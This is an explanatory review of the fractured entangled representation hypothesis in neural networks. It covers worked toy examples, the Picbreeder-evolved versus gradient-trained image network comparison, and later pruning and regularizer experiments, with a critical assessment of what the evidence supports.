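# Fractured and entangled representations in large neural networks: the concern and the evidence for and against it

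## What the hypothesis says

Kumar, Clune and colleagues proposed the fractured entangled representation hypothesis in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (May 2025). It holds that the usual way of training a neural network tends to leave its knowledge badly organised, with the same concept computed separately in several places (fracture) and unrelated concepts handled by the same parts of the network (entanglement). They add that a network can have this fault even if it gives the right output for every possible input.

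The main evidence for the hypothesis comes from very small networks that each draw a single picture, the best known being a skull. Its proponents suspect that large language models also have fractured and entangled representations. It is still an open question whether they do, and whether it would matter.

### Weights, neurons and gradient descent

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. In a language model, the input encodes a stretch of text, and the output gives a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. Layers of hidden neurons are between the input and output. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable factors called weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple fixed function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. A network's representation is the pattern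 of activations it uses to encode its input and compute its output.

Training needs a loss, a single number that measures how far the outputs fall from the desired ones. Gradient descent works out, for each weight, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed a little. It then moves the weight downhill:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss

and repeats this a great many times. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples. Kumar and colleagues write "conventional SGD" for something narrower, the use of this method on a network of fixed design with a single set target, and "conventional gradient descent" has that meaning here.

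A plain training loss depends only on a network's outputs, so two networks with the same outputs get the same loss even if they compute them differently. Also, a weight changes only if it affected the output on the current training examples. Most of the argument about fracture is based on these two facts.

### Fracture, entanglement and their opposite

A representation is fractured when the information behind one concept is split into disconnected pieces, and the network uses different pieces in different contexts. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model that counts bricks and apples with two mechanisms that have nothing in common, although one mechanism would be enough for both.

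A representation is entangled when it mixes things that should be independent. In an image generator, the neurons that change a person's hair colour might also change the foliage behind them, and it might be impossible to change one without the other. The counting model's representation would also be entangled if the kind of object being counted interfered with the count.

The hypothesis is that training a deep network toward a specific objective, typically by gradient descent, tends to produce a representation that is both fractured and entangled (FER). The opposite ideal is a unified factored representation (UFR), in which the network computes each concept once and keeps independent concepts apart. Kumar and colleagues compare an FER to code full of special cases and copied, slightly altered passages, and a UFR to a program that defines each function once and reuses it.

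Kenneth Stanley, one of the paper's four authors, used the human body to explain the same distinction in an August 2025 interview on The Jim Rutt Show, *Ken Stanley on the AI Representation Problem*. A person's left and right arms grow from largely the same genes even though the heart sits on one side, so reuse does not require perfect symmetry. A body in which a longer arm always came with a longer nose would be entangled.

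Both definitions contain a "should", which makes them difficult to apply because somebody has to decide that counting is one concept and that hair and foliage are two. The decision is easy for the halves of a face but much harder for most of what a language model has learned, where two careful people could disagree about whether a pair of mechanisms ought to have been one. A numerical measure would help, but Stanley conceded in The Jim Rutt Show interview that no good general one exists. Measuring how far a network can be compressed is a partial solution, because reuse makes for a shorter description. But it reveals little about entanglement, since the most compact encoding of a skull might well have no separate control for winking one eye.

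### An illustration with numbers

Two tiny networks, made up for the purpose, show what fracture does. The first has one hidden neuron that computes |x|, the size of x without its sign, and one weight a:

y = a|x|

The second has two hidden neurons, one active for positive x and one for negative x, each with its own weight:

y = a₁·max(x, 0) + a₂·max(−x, 0)

When a = a₁ = a₂ = 2, the two functions give the same output for every x, so no test of their outputs could distinguish them.

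Both networks return 2 at x = 1. Each is now trained on one new example, which sets the target there to 3. With half the squared error as the loss, ½(y − 3)², the slope with respect to y is 2 − 3 = −1. In the first network, the slope with respect to a is −1 × |1| = −1, so one step of size 1 raises a from 2 to 3. This also raises the output at x = −1 to 3, without any new example there. In the second network, a₁ also rises to 3, but a₂ stays at 2 because it is multiplied by max(−1, 0), which is zero. The output at x = −1 therefore stays at 2.

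Fracture is a fault only where the cases that the network handles separately really do follow the same rule. If the true rule is symmetric, the first network has learned something about negative numbers without extra training, and the second has missed it. If the rule differs on the two sides, sharing has made a correct answer wrong.

Entanglement needs a different pair of formulas. Suppose a network controls the size and hue of a drawn object like this:

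size = w, hue = w + b

With w = 2 and b = 1, the size (w) is 2 and the hue (w + b) is 3. Training on an example with a target size of 3 moves w to 3, which also changes the hue to 4, even though the example had no target for hue. Suppose the next example has a target hue of 3. A training step that lowers both weights by ½ restores the hue, but it also reduces the size to 2.5, undoing half of the first correction. Training on both targets together would settle at w = 3 and b = 0, where both are right. The problem can therefore be fixed, but only if the training on size also includes a target for hue.

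The faults in these formulas were built in by hand, so the formulas are not evidence of which arrangement gradient descent will find when a network could learn either. The hypothesis is pessimistic and holds that gradient descent tends to find the faulty one. The formulas do show why outputs alone cannot reveal which arrangement a network has learned. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes this point in terms of causal models, in which two representations can be equivalent on all observations and still disagree under intervention. In the example, the intervention was the training step.

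### Representational optimism

Kumar and colleagues challenge an assumption they call representational optimism, the hope that good representations develop on their own as developers add data and computing power. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that shares two authors with the first, describes a stronger version, in which a network that achieves low loss has invariably learned good representations. The versions differ because a person could expect representations to improve steadily with scale and still doubt that a particular low-loss network has good ones.

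Kumar and colleagues say that hardly anyone states this view outright, and Stanley agreed with his interviewer that "assumption" was the right word for it. They think it underlies research on scaling, which tracks how performance improves with size and data, and OpenAI's 2020 report on its language model GPT-3. The passage they quote from that report seems to be weak support. It describes how the field moved from word vectors to deeper networks that formed "stronger representations", which in context means representations that serve later tasks better. It doesn't describe how concepts are laid out inside the networks.

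They also cite *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), which comes closer. It conjectures that networks trained on different data for different purposes converge on a shared statistical model of reality, and that scale drives the convergence. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) restates the claim as growing similarity between representations of different kinds of data, such as pictures and text. But similarity between networks doesn't show that the representations within each network are unified. For example, two models could represent the same inputs as similar even if each model used five unconnected mechanisms for counting.

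Sheppard and colleagues see this assumption in interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside networks. When researchers cannot make sense of a network, they tend to blame their tools and seldom consider that the network may have learned a jumbled representation. This is a fair complaint, but the paper acknowledges that an unreadable representation may also be a good one of an unfamiliar kind, and that nobody yet knows how to tell the two cases apart. An unreadable network therefore does not, by itself, support the pessimistic view over the optimistic one.

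### The predicted harms

Kumar and colleagues expect damage in three areas. The first is generalization where training data are sparse. There a network has to apply principles it learned elsewhere, and it may fail to do so if it learned a principle only as separate pieces that each cover a narrow range of cases. They expect the worst damage at the edge of human knowledge, where there is little text to learn from. Sheppard and colleagues have since suggested that a single model may be uneven in this way, close to UFR on well-covered topics and fractured on thinly covered ones. If so, the optimists could be right about most of what people ask of a model.

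Creativity is the second ability that the hypothesis says these representations may harm. To imagine a new thing of a familiar kind, one has to change some of its regularities and keep the rest. A butterfly with one small wing still looks plausible if the wing's pattern shrinks too. The supporting evidence comes from weight sweeps, which vary one weight through a range of values to show how the picture changes. Some networks produced new skulls, while others produced badly distorted images. This is suggestive, but extending it to language models is a large step, because a small image network has to change its weights to draw anything new, whereas a language model writes new text with its weights fixed.

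Fracture would also hinder continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge after initial training. If a model does arithmetic one way for calculus and another way for physics, learning a better method in calculus doesn't improve its physics. This follows almost directly from the definition of fracture, and the step at x = 1 above is a small example. In The Jim Rutt Show interview, Stanley argued that each new layer of knowledge added to an entangled representation should cost more than the last, and that the enormous expense of training today's models may be a symptom of this. He presented this as one school of thought among others, and the expense has many other possible causes.

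### What the authors hold back from claiming

The 2025 paper is a position paper and proposes no solution or new algorithm. (Sheppard and colleagues have since offered a first remedy, a small second network that pushes the main one toward more regular activations during training.) The paper does not claim that all gradient descent must produce FER. It suggests that gradient descent might produce much less when it seeks novelty instead of one fixed target, and that modern language models may already benefit from features that the paper's small networks lack. It also expects evolutionary algorithms and other methods to produce FER when they pursue a single fixed objective, and it treats the objective as a more likely cause than the way the weights are updated.

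They call UFR an ideal that may not be attainable in practice. Stanley described it as probably a matter of degree, with human brains somewhat further along than language models. He also acknowledged that the picture networks have dozens to hundreds of connections while large language models have billions of weights, and that the signs of FER in the large models are indirect. He would bet that large models have the problem, but he does not consider it proved and does not know how bad it is.

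### Five claims to keep apart

The hypothesis can refer to any of five claims, and evidence for one often has little bearing on the others.

1. *The fault occurs in small networks.* This is the easiest to check, because in a network that draws one picture a researcher can look at every neuron and vary every weight. What counts is whether the result holds across pictures, network designs, random starting weights and training settings. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) takes it as a starting point, describing networks that match the target picture while failing to reuse its symmetries cleanly.

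2. *It occurs in large networks.* Behaviour can give hints, as when a model performs a task with one kind of object and fails with another. Good behaviour settles nothing, since the hypothesis allows for it. Inspection is better but has traps of its own. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) found that several circuits, meaning groups of connected components, can each account for the same ability of a language model with hardly any overlap. That sounds like fracture, but fracture also requires that different mechanisms serve different contexts. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), switching off any single unit of a certain type barely changed the model's error, while switching off the whole group raised it substantially. Many redundant copies would produce that result, and so would one computation spread over many units. A more telling test would change a mechanism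 in one context and look for the change in another.

3. *It does harm.* Messy insides and poor performance in the same weak model prove little, because a weak model would probably have both. The useful comparison is between networks with equal scores and different internals, given the same new thing to learn. Lehman and Stanley have a report forthcoming on whether UFR protects a network from losing old skills as it acquires new ones, which is the right sort of question.

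4. *It is hard to repair.* Kumar and colleagues think that unifying a fractured concept late in training would probably take a great deal of data or computation, if it can be done at all. The two-weight example needs just one more lesson, at x = −1. A large model might have thousands of pieces in unknown places, or further training might merge them without anyone's help. Attempts to edit a fact, remove a skill or retrain a model bear on this, provided that someone checks whether the change carries over to contexts that the intervention did not touch.

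5. *Another way of building models avoids it.* The existing example is Picbreeder, a website where people bred small image networks by choosing pictures they liked. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) repeated the exercise with AI models doing the choosing. The skull network it examined was much less fractured than the one from gradient descent, though it had no neat separate controls for eyes or mouth. For large systems the candidates include populations of diverse models, and a fair test would ask for less of the fault at equal performance and similar cost. Such a system might also do well for reasons unrelated to representation, so its success alone would not confirm the other four claims.

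## The experiment with evolved and trained image networks

Kumar and colleagues chose three pictures that people had bred on Picbreeder (a skull, a butterfly and an apple) and trained a new network to copy each one. They could then compare two small networks for each picture, one evolved and one trained, with nearly identical outputs.

### How an image network draws

An image network, technically a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), draws a picture by running once for every pixel. It takes four inputs: the pixel's horizontal position x and vertical position y, which both run from −1 to 1; its scaled distance from the centre, d = 1.4√(x² + y²); and a constant 1. It outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness.

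The network's only inputs are pixel coordinates, so the finished picture records its entire behaviour. Nobody could make such a record for a language model. Kumar and colleagues therefore compare the skull to everything a language model knows, rather than to a single image from an image generator. The hidden neurons are just as easy to inspect. Plotting one neuron's activation at every pixel gives its activation map, and the maps together show how the picture builds up from layer to layer.

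Picbreeder networks mix several kinds of neuron, and some kinds produce regularities by themselves. A Gaussian neuron applies a bell-shaped function. If its only input is x, its output is

2e^(−x²) − 1

which is about 0.56 at both x = 0.5 and x = −0.5. If horizontal position reaches the rest of the network only through this neuron, the whole picture has to be symmetric. A second, weaker path for x would let the two sides differ a little, as they do in the skull. Sine neurons make it similarly easy to draw repeating patterns.

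### How people bred the pictures

A Picbreeder user saw 15 pictures and picked one or more as parents of the next 15. The site bred the underlying networks with an algorithm called NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), which changes a network's wiring as well as its weights. If the user picked several parents, NEAT lined up the neurons and connections their networks had in common and combined the networks. It then made random changes, or mutations. *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System* (Huizinga, Stanley and Clune, 2017) describes these mutations. Each weight had some chance of moving to a random value near its old one (the variance of the change was 1). Less often, NEAT added a connection or inserted a neuron into an existing connection. No mutation removed neurons or connections, so the networks could only grow.

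Users who liked a result could publish it, and anyone could continue from a published picture. They published more than 10,000 pictures. Some users may have had a short-term goal, but the site didn't set one, and many users usually contributed to a long line of descent.

The skull appeared after 74 generations. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, show some of its ancestors, which look like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. They report that the skull network has 23 functions and 57 connections. According to Kumar and colleagues, left-right symmetry entered the skull's ancestry between generations 20 and 36, well before any ancestor resembled a skull. They suspect that this order of discovery is why the final network is so tidy.

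### Giving gradient descent the same task

NEAT produces networks with irregular wiring, in which a connection may skip several layers. Kumar and colleagues first kept the skull network's wiring, replaced its weights with random ones, and tried to recover the picture with gradient descent. All three runs, each from a different random start, got stuck before producing a good copy.

They then converted each evolved network into an ordinary layered one, a procedure they call layerization. It places each neuron in a later layer than the neurons that feed it. If a neuron in layer 2 feeds one in layer 7, extra neurons in layers 3 to 6 pass its value along unchanged. The evolved connections keep their weights, and all remaining connections have a weight of zero. The new network does exactly the same computation as the old one, but in the standard form, where every neuron in a layer connects to every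 neuron in the next.

For the comparison, the researchers kept this layered design and its mix of neuron types but started again from random weights. They then used gradient descent to reduce the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the network's colours and the target's. Each of the 100,000 training steps used all 65,536 pixels of the 256 × 256 target, so only the starting weights were random. The step size was 0.003, or 0.0003 for the apple. Training went smoothly for all three pictures, and the trained skull is indistinguishable from the original by eye.

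The evolved weights are a well-organised solution within the layered network. So if training arrives at a disorganised solution, it can't be because the network couldn't represent a better one.

The three failed runs complicate this, however. In the layered network, the evolved solution sets a large share of the weights to zero. Training starts from random weights, uses all of them, and includes nothing that pushes any back to zero. The evolved and trained networks therefore differ in how densely they are wired as well as in how they were found, and gradient descent couldn't produce the skull at all with the sparse wiring. The experiment doesn't show how much of the disorder comes from the dense wiring.

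### What the two kinds of network look like inside

In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists to the end. Some neurons correspond to the overall shape and others to the eyes, nose or mouth. In the trained skull network, none of the 12 layers before the output shows this symmetry. Its neurons produce fine, irregular patterns that form a skull only when combined at the output.

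The butterfly gave much the same result. The evolved network specifies each feature of the wings once, whereas the trained one builds the left and right wings separately. Sheppard and colleagues have since repeated the training part of this comparison with 50,000 steps of Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, and again found irregular maps that mostly don't capture the symmetry. The result is therefore less likely to depend on one unlucky run or one set of training settings, although they used the same picture and layered design.

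The skull and butterfly are mainly examples of fracture, and the apple, which tests something other than symmetry, is the clearest example of entanglement. The apple's evolved network computes the background, body and stem separately and combines them later. The trained network doesn't clearly divide them, and nearly every neuron contributes to all three.

Kumar and colleagues also count the distinct activation maps, finding 24 in the evolved skull and far more in the trained one. This is the closest the comparison comes to a measurement, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Layerization guarantees many duplicate maps in the evolved network, because the extra neurons only carry earlier values forward. The corresponding neurons in the trained network start with random weights on everything in the layer below, so there is no reason to expect exact copies. Even a fairly well-organised trained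 network would probably have many more than 24 distinct maps.

The weight sweeps showed a similar contrast. One weight in the evolved skull controls how far the mouth opens, and another makes an eye wink, which breaks the symmetry in an orderly way. A weight in the evolved apple swings the stem around the top of the fruit. Sweeps of the trained skull distort it without producing a recognisable alternative. Some sweeps of the trained apple change a nameable feature, such as its size, but the stem changes too. In another sweep, the stem and the background change colour together.

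The maps and sweeps are partly dependent on each other. If every neuron in a layer has a symmetric map, any change to the weights leading out of that layer leaves the picture symmetric. The orderly sweeps of the skull and butterfly therefore result partly from the symmetric maps. Symmetry alone would not produce separate controls for the mouth or the stem, so those controls are additional information.

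### Whether the order could be hidden

One objection is that these networks contain an odd mixture of sines and Gaussians, which might train badly. Kumar and colleagues repeated the training with networks made only of ReLU neurons, the standard type that replaces negative values with zero. The trained networks were still disorganised for all three pictures. In the ReLU network trained on the skull, the maps contain skull shapes overlaid with erratic fine patterns that cancel out in the final image.

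This shows that the unusual neurons did not cause the disorder, though some asymmetry is unavoidable in the first layer of a ReLU network. A ReLU neuron there that uses x can't have a symmetric map unless it is inactive everywhere, so two such neurons have to work together to treat left and right alike. The evidence against the ReLU networks is the disorder in later layers, where symmetric maps were possible.

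The other objection is harder to answer. A layer's information lies in the combined activity of its neurons, and looking at them one at a time may be the wrong way to divide it up. Suppose a layer has two neurons:

h₁ = (1 − x²) + x
h₂ = (1 − x²) − x

At x = 0.5 the two neurons output 1.25 and 0.25, and at x = −0.5 they output 0.25 and 1.25. Each map looks lopsided, but their sum is 2(1 − x²), which is symmetric, and their difference is 2x, which is twice the position. The next layer can add or subtract the two outputs as easily as it can use them separately. The neurons are one set of axes (a basis) for the layer's activity, and rotating the axes can reveal order that no single neuron shows.

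Kumar and colleagues tried two ways around this. One was to apply principal component analysis to each layer of the trained skull. This method rotates the axes so that the first captures as much of the variation across pixels as possible, the second captures as much as possible of what is left, and so on. The resulting maps were slightly better organised than those of the raw neurons but still much less organised than those of the evolved skull.

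Principal component analysis is a stronger test for left-right symmetry than it may appear, because the grid of pixels is symmetric. A map that is the same on both sides therefore has zero correlation with a map that changes sign from one side to the other. If rotating the axes could split a layer cleanly into maps of these two types, principal component analysis would find such a split, except where components had equal variance. It would find the split in the two-neuron example above. The messy components therefore make it unlikely that the trained skull's layers as a whole have a hidden symmetric arrangement. The layers could still contain a few symmetric directions among many disordered ones, or a clean set of axes that are not at right angles.

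The analysis is much less informative about whether the network represents the eyes separately from the mouth. Even if two features are perfectly distinct, the components will blend them when the features vary together or by similar amounts.

Their second check changed many weights at once. They picked a random layer and a random column of its weight matrix, which holds the weights between one neuron and the whole of a neighbouring layer, and moved that column in a random direction. If the meaningful controls of a trained network were merely spread over several weights, some of these sweeps might find them. They produced meaningless distortions again, while the evolved network still gave recognisable variations that kept the symmetry. (The paper's text describes these pictures as skulls, but the caption calls them butterflies.)

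Kumar and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they describe these sweeps as independent of the choice of axes. The direction in the neighbouring layer is random, but the single neuron at the other end of the weights is still one of the original neurons. Random sampling is also a poor way to find a rare good direction. In a layer of 25 neurons, a random direction typically has a component of only about one fifth along any particular direction, and the rest of the movement would disturb other things. The check shows that good directions are rare in the trained network and common in the evolved one, but not that the trained network has none. Kumar and colleagues say that an exhaustive study would have to consider every other possible transformation.

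So the objection is now much weaker for the skull's symmetry. It is stronger against the claim that the trained networks have no separate controls for different features. Searching for the best direction, instead of a random one, would test that claim better.

### Evolution with a fixed target

The comparison can't distinguish the effect of the search method from the effect of having a fixed goal, because Picbreeder used evolution without a fixed goal and the trained networks used gradient descent with one. An older experiment by Woolley and Stanley helps to separate the two. They took six greyscale pictures from Picbreeder, including the skull and a different butterfly, and used NEAT to evolve each of them again, this time with a computer doing the selecting. The computer scored every candidate on how closely its brightness matched the target, pixel by pixel and between neighbouring pixels.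 The experiment used Picbreeder's mutation code, but the population was ten times as large, at 150, and each run could last 30,000 generations.

Each target had 20 runs. The sizes in the last column are averages over the runs that succeeded.

| Target | Successful runs | Original size | Size when evolved as a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 14 | 6 functions, 5 connections | 19.5 functions, 23.4 connections |
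| Crescent | 11 | 7 functions, 7 connections | 20.3 functions, 26.4 connections |
| Eye | 1 | 10 functions, 16 connections | 18 functions, 24 connections |
| Warp | 0 | 9 functions, 12 connections | none |
| Butterfly | 0 | 25 functions, 75 connections | none |
| Skull | 0 | 23 functions, 57 connections | none |

One user evolved the original Eye in 12 generations. Only one run found it again, and it took 4,840. Woolley and Stanley's explanation is that the Eye's first several ancestors look nothing like an eye, so a computer that selects for resemblance throws them away. It keeps small local improvements instead, each of which adds some structure to fix part of the picture. They argue that building images this way also made the successful networks so large.

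Kumar and colleagues cite this result as a sign that the fixed objective may matter more than the choice between NEAT and gradient descent. The evidence for this is good for the difficulty of reaching a target but thinner for the quality of representations, because the evidence of bloat comes from the three simplest pictures, one of which has a single successful run. The networks that failed to reproduce the skull were smaller than the original, with fewer than 30 connections in the examples shown.

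A more mundane explanation for the bloat is that Picbreeder's mutations never delete anything, so a search that lasts hundreds or thousands of generations can accumulate far more structure than one that lasts 12. The final networks that Woolley and Stanley display mostly have around 20 functions and 25 connections, whatever the target was. If piecemeal construction were the main cause, harder pictures should have led to noticeably larger networks. The uniform size suggests that the search settings contributed substantially. A large network also isn't necessarily fractured, and the study didn't examine activation maps or sweep any weights.

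### How typical the tidy networks are

Huizinga and colleagues examined more of Picbreeder's output to study canalization, a biological term for how some kinds of variation become easy for a species and others become rare. People differ a good deal in leg length, for example, but seldom have one leg much longer than the other. They built a tool that varies the weight of each connection in an image network from −3 to 3 in steps of 0.1, and labelled each connection by what it changed in the picture.

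Their main example is a picture called Spotlight Casting Shadow. Some connections in the network that generates it change only the object, some only the shadow and some only the spotlight. Others resize the object and its shadow together, as one would expect if the object cast the shadow. They found no connection that changed just the object and the spotlight, because the network has no place where it processes those two together without the shadow.

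They then analysed 12 more pictures and found at least some sensible controls in all of them, so the skull, butterfly and apple are unlikely to be exceptions. But the 12 were the pictures from which users had bred the most published descendants, and a picture that varies in interesting ways is more likely to have many descendants. The sample therefore favours Picbreeder's most adaptable networks. In the network for a picture called Dolphin, by contrast, most connections change the eye, snout, head and surrounding water all at once. This network is entangled even though it was produced without gradient descent.

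Huizinga and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are a matter of judgement. As a check, they paid online workers who didn't know the hypothesis to label the connections in the spotlight picture's network, with at least 30 labels for each connection. The workers' labels broadly agreed with the researchers' own, but the researchers could afford this check for only one network. They also ignored changes to the background that appeared only when a weight had moved far from its original value, generally by 1 or more. This is sensible for studying small mutations, but it makes the controls look cleaner.

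They also looked for numerical evidence of good organisation across the site, with less success. They measured the modularity of 9,585 networks, meaning how far the connections fall into clusters, and compared each network with random ones grown from the same parent. The Picbreeder networks were more modular, but only by a median of 0.0039 on a scale whose maximum is 1. Modularity also correlated with the number of direct descendants at 0.026, which is statistically significant in so large a sample but accounts for less than 0.1% of the variation. The case that Picbreeder networks are well organised therefore depends on people looking at individual pictures.

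### What the comparison can support

Kumar and colleagues analysed three of the more than 10,000 published pictures they could have chosen. The evolved network would have looked much worse if they had chosen Dolphin. One clear example is enough to show that tidy networks can exist where gradient descent finds untidy ones, so the choice of pictures matters little for that claim. It matters more for any claim about what open-ended search usually produces.

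The experiment needs many gradient descent training runs and a way to score them other than by eye. The paper gives no numerical score for fracture or entanglement and has no blind raters. The contrast in the skull is so stark that most people would probably agree about it, but a simple measure was available. For the skull and butterfly at least, the correlation between each activation map and its mirror image would measure a network's internal symmetry and make it possible to compare dozens of random starts.

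The choice of weight sweeps is a smaller concern. Kumar and colleagues say they picked sweeps that show both networks at their best while remaining typical of the majority, and they have put all the sweeps online, so readers can check whether the selection was biased. A count of how many sweeps in each network preserve the symmetry would still have been more useful than a selection.

A bigger difficulty is that the two networks had different tasks. The evolved network didn't have to match anything when it produced the skull. The trained network then had to copy that skull in every detail, including accidental quirks. Evolution does badly at copying a given picture, as the 20 failed attempts on the skull show. The experiment therefore doesn't show that evolution is a better way of producing a given picture, and Kumar and colleagues say explicitly that they aren't arguing for the superiority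 of Picbreeder's search. A fairer comparison would need pictures from some other source, and it isn't clear that evolution could reproduce them.

Picbreeder's users also supplied information that gradient descent never had. Kumar and colleagues mention research on people's tendency to like symmetry. Whenever users chose a symmetric picture over a lopsided one, they favoured networks with a mechanism for symmetry. The trained network received only the colours of the final picture.

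More importantly, users were in effect running weight sweeps themselves, because the pictures they chose from were mutated versions of the parents, with some weights randomly changed. A network whose picture fell apart under such changes would have had few attractive offspring, and its line would tend to die out. Picbreeder users therefore indirectly selected for networks whose pictures changed gracefully when their weights changed. The experiment's sweeps test for this same quality, both in networks that were selected for it and in networks that were not.

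The difference is still real, and Kumar and colleagues would say it matters because networks that vary well are the ones that can go on to learn new things. But its cause affects what we can conclude about gradient descent. The trained network may be disorganised because nothing in its training depended on how it would respond to a change in its weights. If so, making ordinary training depend on that response might fix the problem without open-ended search. Later attempts to get tidier image networks from gradient descent have had some success by changing the loss or the wiring.

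The analogy with large models is weakest in the training data. The image network is trained on a single skull, with every pixel included at every step, so it never faces an unfamiliar case where a shared mechanism would help. Two separate mechanisms for the left and right sides achieve the same loss as one. A language model is trained on millions of different passages containing arithmetic and has to handle sums it has never seen, which could well push it toward a single mechanism. Kumar and colleagues recognise this difference and suggest training one network on two different skulls, then four, then eight and eventually a vast number, with an extra input that specifies which skull to draw. At some point the network might learn that skulls are symmetric, or it might just add more fractured pieces as its loss falls. They leave that experiment to future work.

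## Experiments that change the wiring or the training loss

The skull network's training did not favour tidy solutions over untidy ones. In 2026 two groups changed this while still using gradient descent and a fixed target picture. One removed most of the network's connections, and the other added a term to the loss that penalises irregular activity. Although these methods are nearly opposite, both produced more orderly activation maps than ordinary training does.

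### Keeping the evolved wiring

The evolved networks are much sparser than the trained ones, which might be enough to explain why they are tidier. Do, Shah and colleagues tested this in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*. They took the layered form of an evolved network and kept every weight that was 0 or 1, to preserve the wiring. They then gave the other weights new random values and trained them with Adam.

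Many of the resulting maps were symmetric, but the organisation was only partial and depended on the training settings. Training never recovered the evolved solution, even though this wiring allows it. The right wiring therefore helps a good deal but doesn't guarantee the result. The wiring also came from the evolved network, so this method is of little use to anyone who doesn't already have a well-organised network.

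### Removing similar neurons

The group's second method, similarity-based pruning, doesn't need the evolved wiring. It starts with a densely connected network that has already learned the picture. Within each layer, it compares the activation maps f and g of every pair of neurons by their cosine similarity:

similarity = (f · g) / (‖f‖ ‖g‖)

The similarity score is 1 if the two maps have the same pattern and 0 if they are unrelated. The method matches each neuron with the one most similar to it. If their similarity exceeds a threshold, it deletes one of the two at random by setting all its incoming and outgoing weights to zero. Training then continues with the remaining neurons, and the procedure repeats. Two rounds reduced the skull network from 5,477 weights to 343.

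Do and colleagues set the threshold surprisingly low, at 1 divided by the number of active neurons in the layer, which is 0.04 for a layer with 25 active neurons. Two maps that barely resemble each other can exceed that, so the method probably deletes many neurons that had different functions and relies on the further training to make up for the loss.

The networks pruned by similarity had clearer and more symmetric maps. The choice of which connections to keep evidently matters more than the number kept, because three standard pruning methods left networks of similar size without producing the same order. One of them, Wanda, kept 1,404 of the skull network's weights, the same number as the first round of similarity-based pruning, and its maps were still disorganised.

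### What the score rewards

Do and colleagues also tried to use a numerical score instead of judging by eye. They added 0.5 to one non-zero weight at a time, redrew the picture, and showed it to a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. The score is the fraction of weights for which the model answered "Yes".

The three standard pruning methods scored 0 on every picture. Similarity-based pruning scored between 0.05 and 0.07 with Adam. It did better with Muon, a newer optimizer that makes the changes to a layer's weights less alike. The most thorough version of Muon raised the scores to 0.18 for the skull, 0.28 for the butterfly and 0.24 for the apple. The highest scores in the paper's table (0.63, 0.86 and 0.57) are almost certainly for the evolved originals, since the other rows account for all the pruned networks. If so, the best pruned networks scored roughly a third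 as high as the originals.

These numbers are hard to interpret because the paper describes the question in two incompatible ways. According to its definition, "Yes" means that the picture still shows the same object. A weight that has no effect on the picture would then pass, and a network could raise its score by having many weights that do almost nothing. But under the prompt printed in the appendix, "Yes" means that the picture has changed meaningfully, such as by losing a part or turning into a different object. A weight that has no effect would then fail, and one that turns the skull into something else would pass.

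Neither question tests for what made the evolved skull remarkable, which was that one weight could open the mouth without changing the rest of the skull. A better score would require that the object stay recognizable and that a nameable feature change. The researchers acknowledge that their measure is imperfect and note that its ranking matches how the maps look. That seems right, but it means the argument still depends mostly on the maps.

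### Depth, other pictures and several pictures at once

The effect was very sensitive to the number of layers. Do and colleagues varied the depth by up to three layers in each direction and applied the same pruning each time. For every picture, the score peaked at one depth and dropped quickly on both sides. The best depth for the skull was 12 layers, the same as in the evolved network, and the orderly maps disappeared with 11 or 13 layers.

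One extra layer hardly changes what a network can compute, so a lack of capacity is an unlikely explanation. The result could be due to chance, because the paper describes no repeated runs from different random starts for these pictures. However, a peak appeared for all three pictures and with each optimizer, which makes chance less likely.

The researchers estimate the best depth from how well the picture compresses as a PNG file, on the theory that more complex pictures need more layers. The estimate is usually within six layers of the best depth. That still leaves up to 13 depths to try, and missing the best one by a single layer can be enough to lose the effect.

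With this search over depths, the method also worked on pictures that nobody had bred on Picbreeder, including a car and a cat. This was a broader test than the original comparison, which used only targets that evolution had already produced in a tidy form. Results were weaker for a scene with a red cube and a yellow sphere, and for a real butterfly against a background. The search also makes the successes less like ordinary training, because the researchers adjusted the depth to get the best score for organisation.

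The least encouraging result came from training one network on the skull, butterfly and apple together, with an extra input of −1, 0 or 1 to select the picture. The same pruning produced no visible organisation. Kumar and colleagues proposed a somewhat similar experiment, in which one network would learn more and more skulls. But these three pictures have little in common apart from their symmetry, so a network would gain much less from reusing components across them than across a thousand skulls. Even so, the method would need much more work before it could help a language model.

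A toy experiment in the same paper did use repeated runs, training ten networks at each combination of width and depth. The input was three switches, each of which added a pattern of stripes to an 8 × 8 picture. The researchers counted a network as well organised if the neurons in its first hidden layer mostly responded to one switch each. This happened most often with six neurons per layer and became steadily rarer in wider networks. If the same were true of large models, making them bigger would make the problem worse. But the task has only eight possible inputs, and a wide layer could keep the switches separate in combinations of neurons, which this measure would miss.

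### A loss that includes the representation

Sheppard and colleagues changed the loss but not the wiring. The original hypothesis is that fractured and entangled representations come more from the fixed objective than from the way the weights are updated, so changing the loss tests it more directly.

The unified factored organizer (UFO) is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow middle layer called a bottleneck. Its input comes from the activations of another network, the main one. An autoencoder can reproduce its inputs well only if they have enough in common to fit through the bottleneck, so the UFO's error measures how irregular the main network's activity is.

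In the simplest version, each input rₖ is the activation map of one hidden neuron, rescaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. The rescaling prevents the main network from lowering the error just by making all its activations smaller. If the organizer reconstructs the map as r̂ₖ, its average error over K neurons and n training examples is:

L_aux = (1 / Kn) × Σₖ ‖r̂ₖ − rₖ‖²

The main network then learns to reduce this error along with its error on the task:

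L_total = L_task + λ × L_aux

The factor λ sets the weight given to regularity. It starts at zero, so the main network can begin learning the picture without regard to regularity, and rises to a fixed value over the first few thousand steps.

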